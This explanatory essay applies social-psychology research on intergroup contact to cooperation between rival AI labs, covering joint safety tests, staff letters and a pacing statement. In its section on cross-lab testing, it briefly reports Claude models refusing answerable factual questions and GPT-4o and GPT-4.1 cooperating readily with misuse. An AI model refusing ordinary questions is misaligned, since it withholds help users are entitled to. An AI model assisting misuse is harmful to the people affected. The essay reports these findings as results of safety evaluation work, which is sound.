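Miles Hewstone and Rupert Brown recommended in 1986 that groups work together without giving up their separate identities. If an OpenAI researcher gets to know a colleague from Google DeepMind only as an individual, she may like him but decide that he is an exception. She is more likely to change her opinion of DeepMind if she keeps thinking of him as typical of the people there.

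Working together can also make people defend the difference between their groups. Brown and Gillian Wade had pairs of student teams produce a magazine article together. Teams felt friendlier toward their partners when each had its own job, such as writing the text or designing the layout, than when the division of work was unclear. Two labs testing a model together could also take separate jobs, with one looking for cyberattack skills and the other for deception, so that each could be proud of its part.

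Reminding people which lab they belong to can revive the rivalry. Gaertner and Dovidio later accepted that people can identify with their own group and a shared one at the same time, but doubted that this always helps. After a bank merger, for example, strong loyalty to one's old bank may be a sign that the merger is failing. That concern applies less to rival labs, which have no plans to merge.

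### Mixed soccer teams in Iraq

In a field experiment published in 2020, Salma Mousa studied amateur soccer players in northern Iraq. The players were Christians whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes, and many distrusted Muslims. She randomly assigned some teams to add Muslim players and others to add more Christians. The teams then played in a league for about two months.

Christians with Muslim teammates were more likely to vote to give a sportsmanship award to a Muslim on another team. They were also more likely to sign up for a mixed team the next season and to be training with Muslims six months later. Outside soccer, they were not substantially more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or to attend a mixed social event, and their opinions of Muslims in general did not consistently improve.

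The vote for a player on another team shows that the effect reached some people outside the players' own teams, but only within the league. The players may also have avoided Mosul for good reasons unrelated to prejudice, such as fear of violence.

In 2019 Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green reviewed 27 studies of contact between groups that assigned people at random and measured the results at least a day later. Contact typically reduced prejudice, though less so for racial and ethnic prejudice. None of this research involved competing technology companies, whose staff may have accurate complaints about one another.

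Talking with people outside Anthropic seems to have changed Zarkesh more than playing together changed the soccer players, since he came to think better of OpenAI as a whole. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* reports that he now calls his earlier attitude toward Sam Altman "far too cynical." He also thinks a lab can't easily lead its rivals by example once it has alienated them. But he had just left Anthropic, which may have mattered as much as the conversations.

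### The labs test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and published the results that August. OpenAI found that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure, while its own models answered more of them but made more mistakes. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 at least as well aligned as its own models in most of its tests. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated more readily with misuse.

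Anthropic published an assessment of o3 that a lab determined to look better than its rival would be unlikely to publish. But each company knew the other was about to publish a report on its models, so both had a reason to be fair.

That same August, news broke that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of violating its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. As in the soccer league, the two sides could cooperate on one thing while in conflict over another.

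### Support for Anthropic against the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Staff at Google and OpenAI published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided," asking their own leaders to keep the same limits. The letter had more than 200 signatures when Axios published *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, by the time of Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

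The number eventually reached nearly 900, according to Nolan's (2026) *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. In March, after the government labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk," employees of the two companies also filed a court brief supporting the company. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* reports 37 signers. One was Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. They signed in a personal capacity while Dario Amodei was accusing Altman of "straight up lies."

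The staff who signed the brief were therefore friendlier to a rival than the chief executives were. But they also had an interest in the outcome, because the government could treat their own employers the same way. They warned in the brief of damage to the whole American AI industry.

The letter could also have worked without improving anyone's opinion of Anthropic. *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic* (Reece, 2026) quotes the letter's claim that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand." Suppose refusing the Pentagon's terms would cost a company $100 million if it refused alone and $20 million if its rival refused too, and its leaders would pay up to $60 million to avoid accepting. If they saw a 30 percent chance that the rival would refuse, the expected cost of refusing would be $76 million, so they would accept.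 If a letter from the rival's staff raised that chance to 70 percent, the expected cost would fall to $44 million and they would refuse, even if they still despised the rival. OpenAI's leaders signed a deal with the Pentagon despite the letter.

### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

Many more people signed the July 2026 statement asking for government help in pacing AI development. An early copy of the list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces headcounts that Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn on the same day, which give these rough shares:

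| Employer | Signatories | Headcount | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | – | – |

The Google headcount appears to cover only Google DeepMind, while the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. So the true share at DeepMind is probably below 1.9 percent. Trask gave no headcount for Meta. LinkedIn profiles can be out of date.

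Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. They may worry more about AI, or may have found it easier to sign because Amodei and several other co-founders had. Signing took little courage at either company, since both endorsed the statement and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). More than 90 percent of each lab's staff hadn't signed when Trask counted, but many may not have seen the statement yet. Willison gives a later total of 1,324.

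The signatories didn't have to think well of one another, since someone who distrusts every other lab has an especially good reason to want tools for checking on them. The Decoder observes that the signatories don't agree. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that careless pacing could do more harm than good, while David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown. Amodei signed, and so did Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in protest six weeks later.

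The quarrels soon resumed, and in September the two companies disputed who deserved credit for an AI-assisted solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations. Murgia reports that a mathematician and his collaborator from Anthropic had been close to solving it when OpenAI solved it with about 10,000 AI agents.

### Measuring whether joint work helps

The model tests, the Pentagon letter and the July statement show that people at rival labs can cooperate. Nobody measured their bias before or after, so these cases can't show whether cooperation reduced it. The participants also chose to take part, and those least hostile to other labs were probably the most willing.

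A lab could find out by choosing at random which of its volunteers join a project with a rival. Suppose 100 Google DeepMind researchers apply to test models with OpenAI, and 50 get a place. Six months later, everyone rates how carefully several people and companies handle safety, from 0 to 10. The invented results below are averages:

| | Joined the project | Didn't get a place |
|---|---|---|
| The OpenAI researchers on the project | 8.0 | 6.0 |
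| OpenAI's other safety researchers | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| xAI's safety researchers | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The people who didn't get a place would judge the OpenAI team from short profiles. In this example, joint work raises the rating of the partners by 2 points and the rating of the partners' colleagues by 0.4, but doesn't change the rating of xAI. That pattern would be close to what Mousa found.

After joint work, researchers may rate a partner lab's reports higher because they have grown too fond of the partner, not because they have become fairer. They should therefore also judge a few test reports with planted errors, some labeled as OpenAI's and some as DeepMind's. If joint work made them fairer, they would find about the same share of the errors under both names. If it only made them friendlier, they might start missing errors in OpenAI's reports as well as their own lab's.

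### The risks of closeness

Labs that work closely together may come to share blind spots. Suppose a model has 100 dangerous flaws and each of two labs has tests that catch 80 percent of them. If the second lab works independently, it should catch 16 of the 20 flaws that the first lab missed, leaving 4. If its staff have learned the same methods and assumptions, it might catch only 5, leaving 15, even though the two labs' results would agree more often.

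Antitrust law also limits cooperation between competitors. Labs can usually publish tests of each other's models, but if they privately agreed to delay their next releases, a regulator might treat this as a conspiracy to restrict supply. Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust as an obstacle when they signed the July statement. A government can remove that obstacle, which is one reason to ask for its help. Antitrust law doesn't stop a lab from slowing down on its own, though.

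A shared identity could also unite the labs against outside critics. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. Anthropic's staff might readily agree with him while they see OpenAI as a rival, and the public benefits when rivals look for each other's faults, even for petty reasons. If the staff came to think of both companies as "us," they might hear his criticism as an attack on people like themselves.

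Some critics thought the July statement was already too gentle. Nate Soares of MIRI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, accused its authors of "softpedaling" the danger. The blogger thezvi, who endorsed the statement, agreed that parts of it were ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and right, because it allowed more people to sign. As a group grows wider, its members may find it harder to say anything that some of them would dispute.

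American labs might also unite against China as a common enemy. Sherif and his colleagues united boys against an outside opponent at their first camp, in 1949, but rejected the method at Robbers Cave because it widened the conflict. When he signed the July statement, Dylan Moore of OpenAI wrote that the United States should keep its edge in AI. Jeff Klingner of Google referred to a larger group, and thought coordination would become possible once "all of us in China & the US" could see that the others wanted to slow down too.
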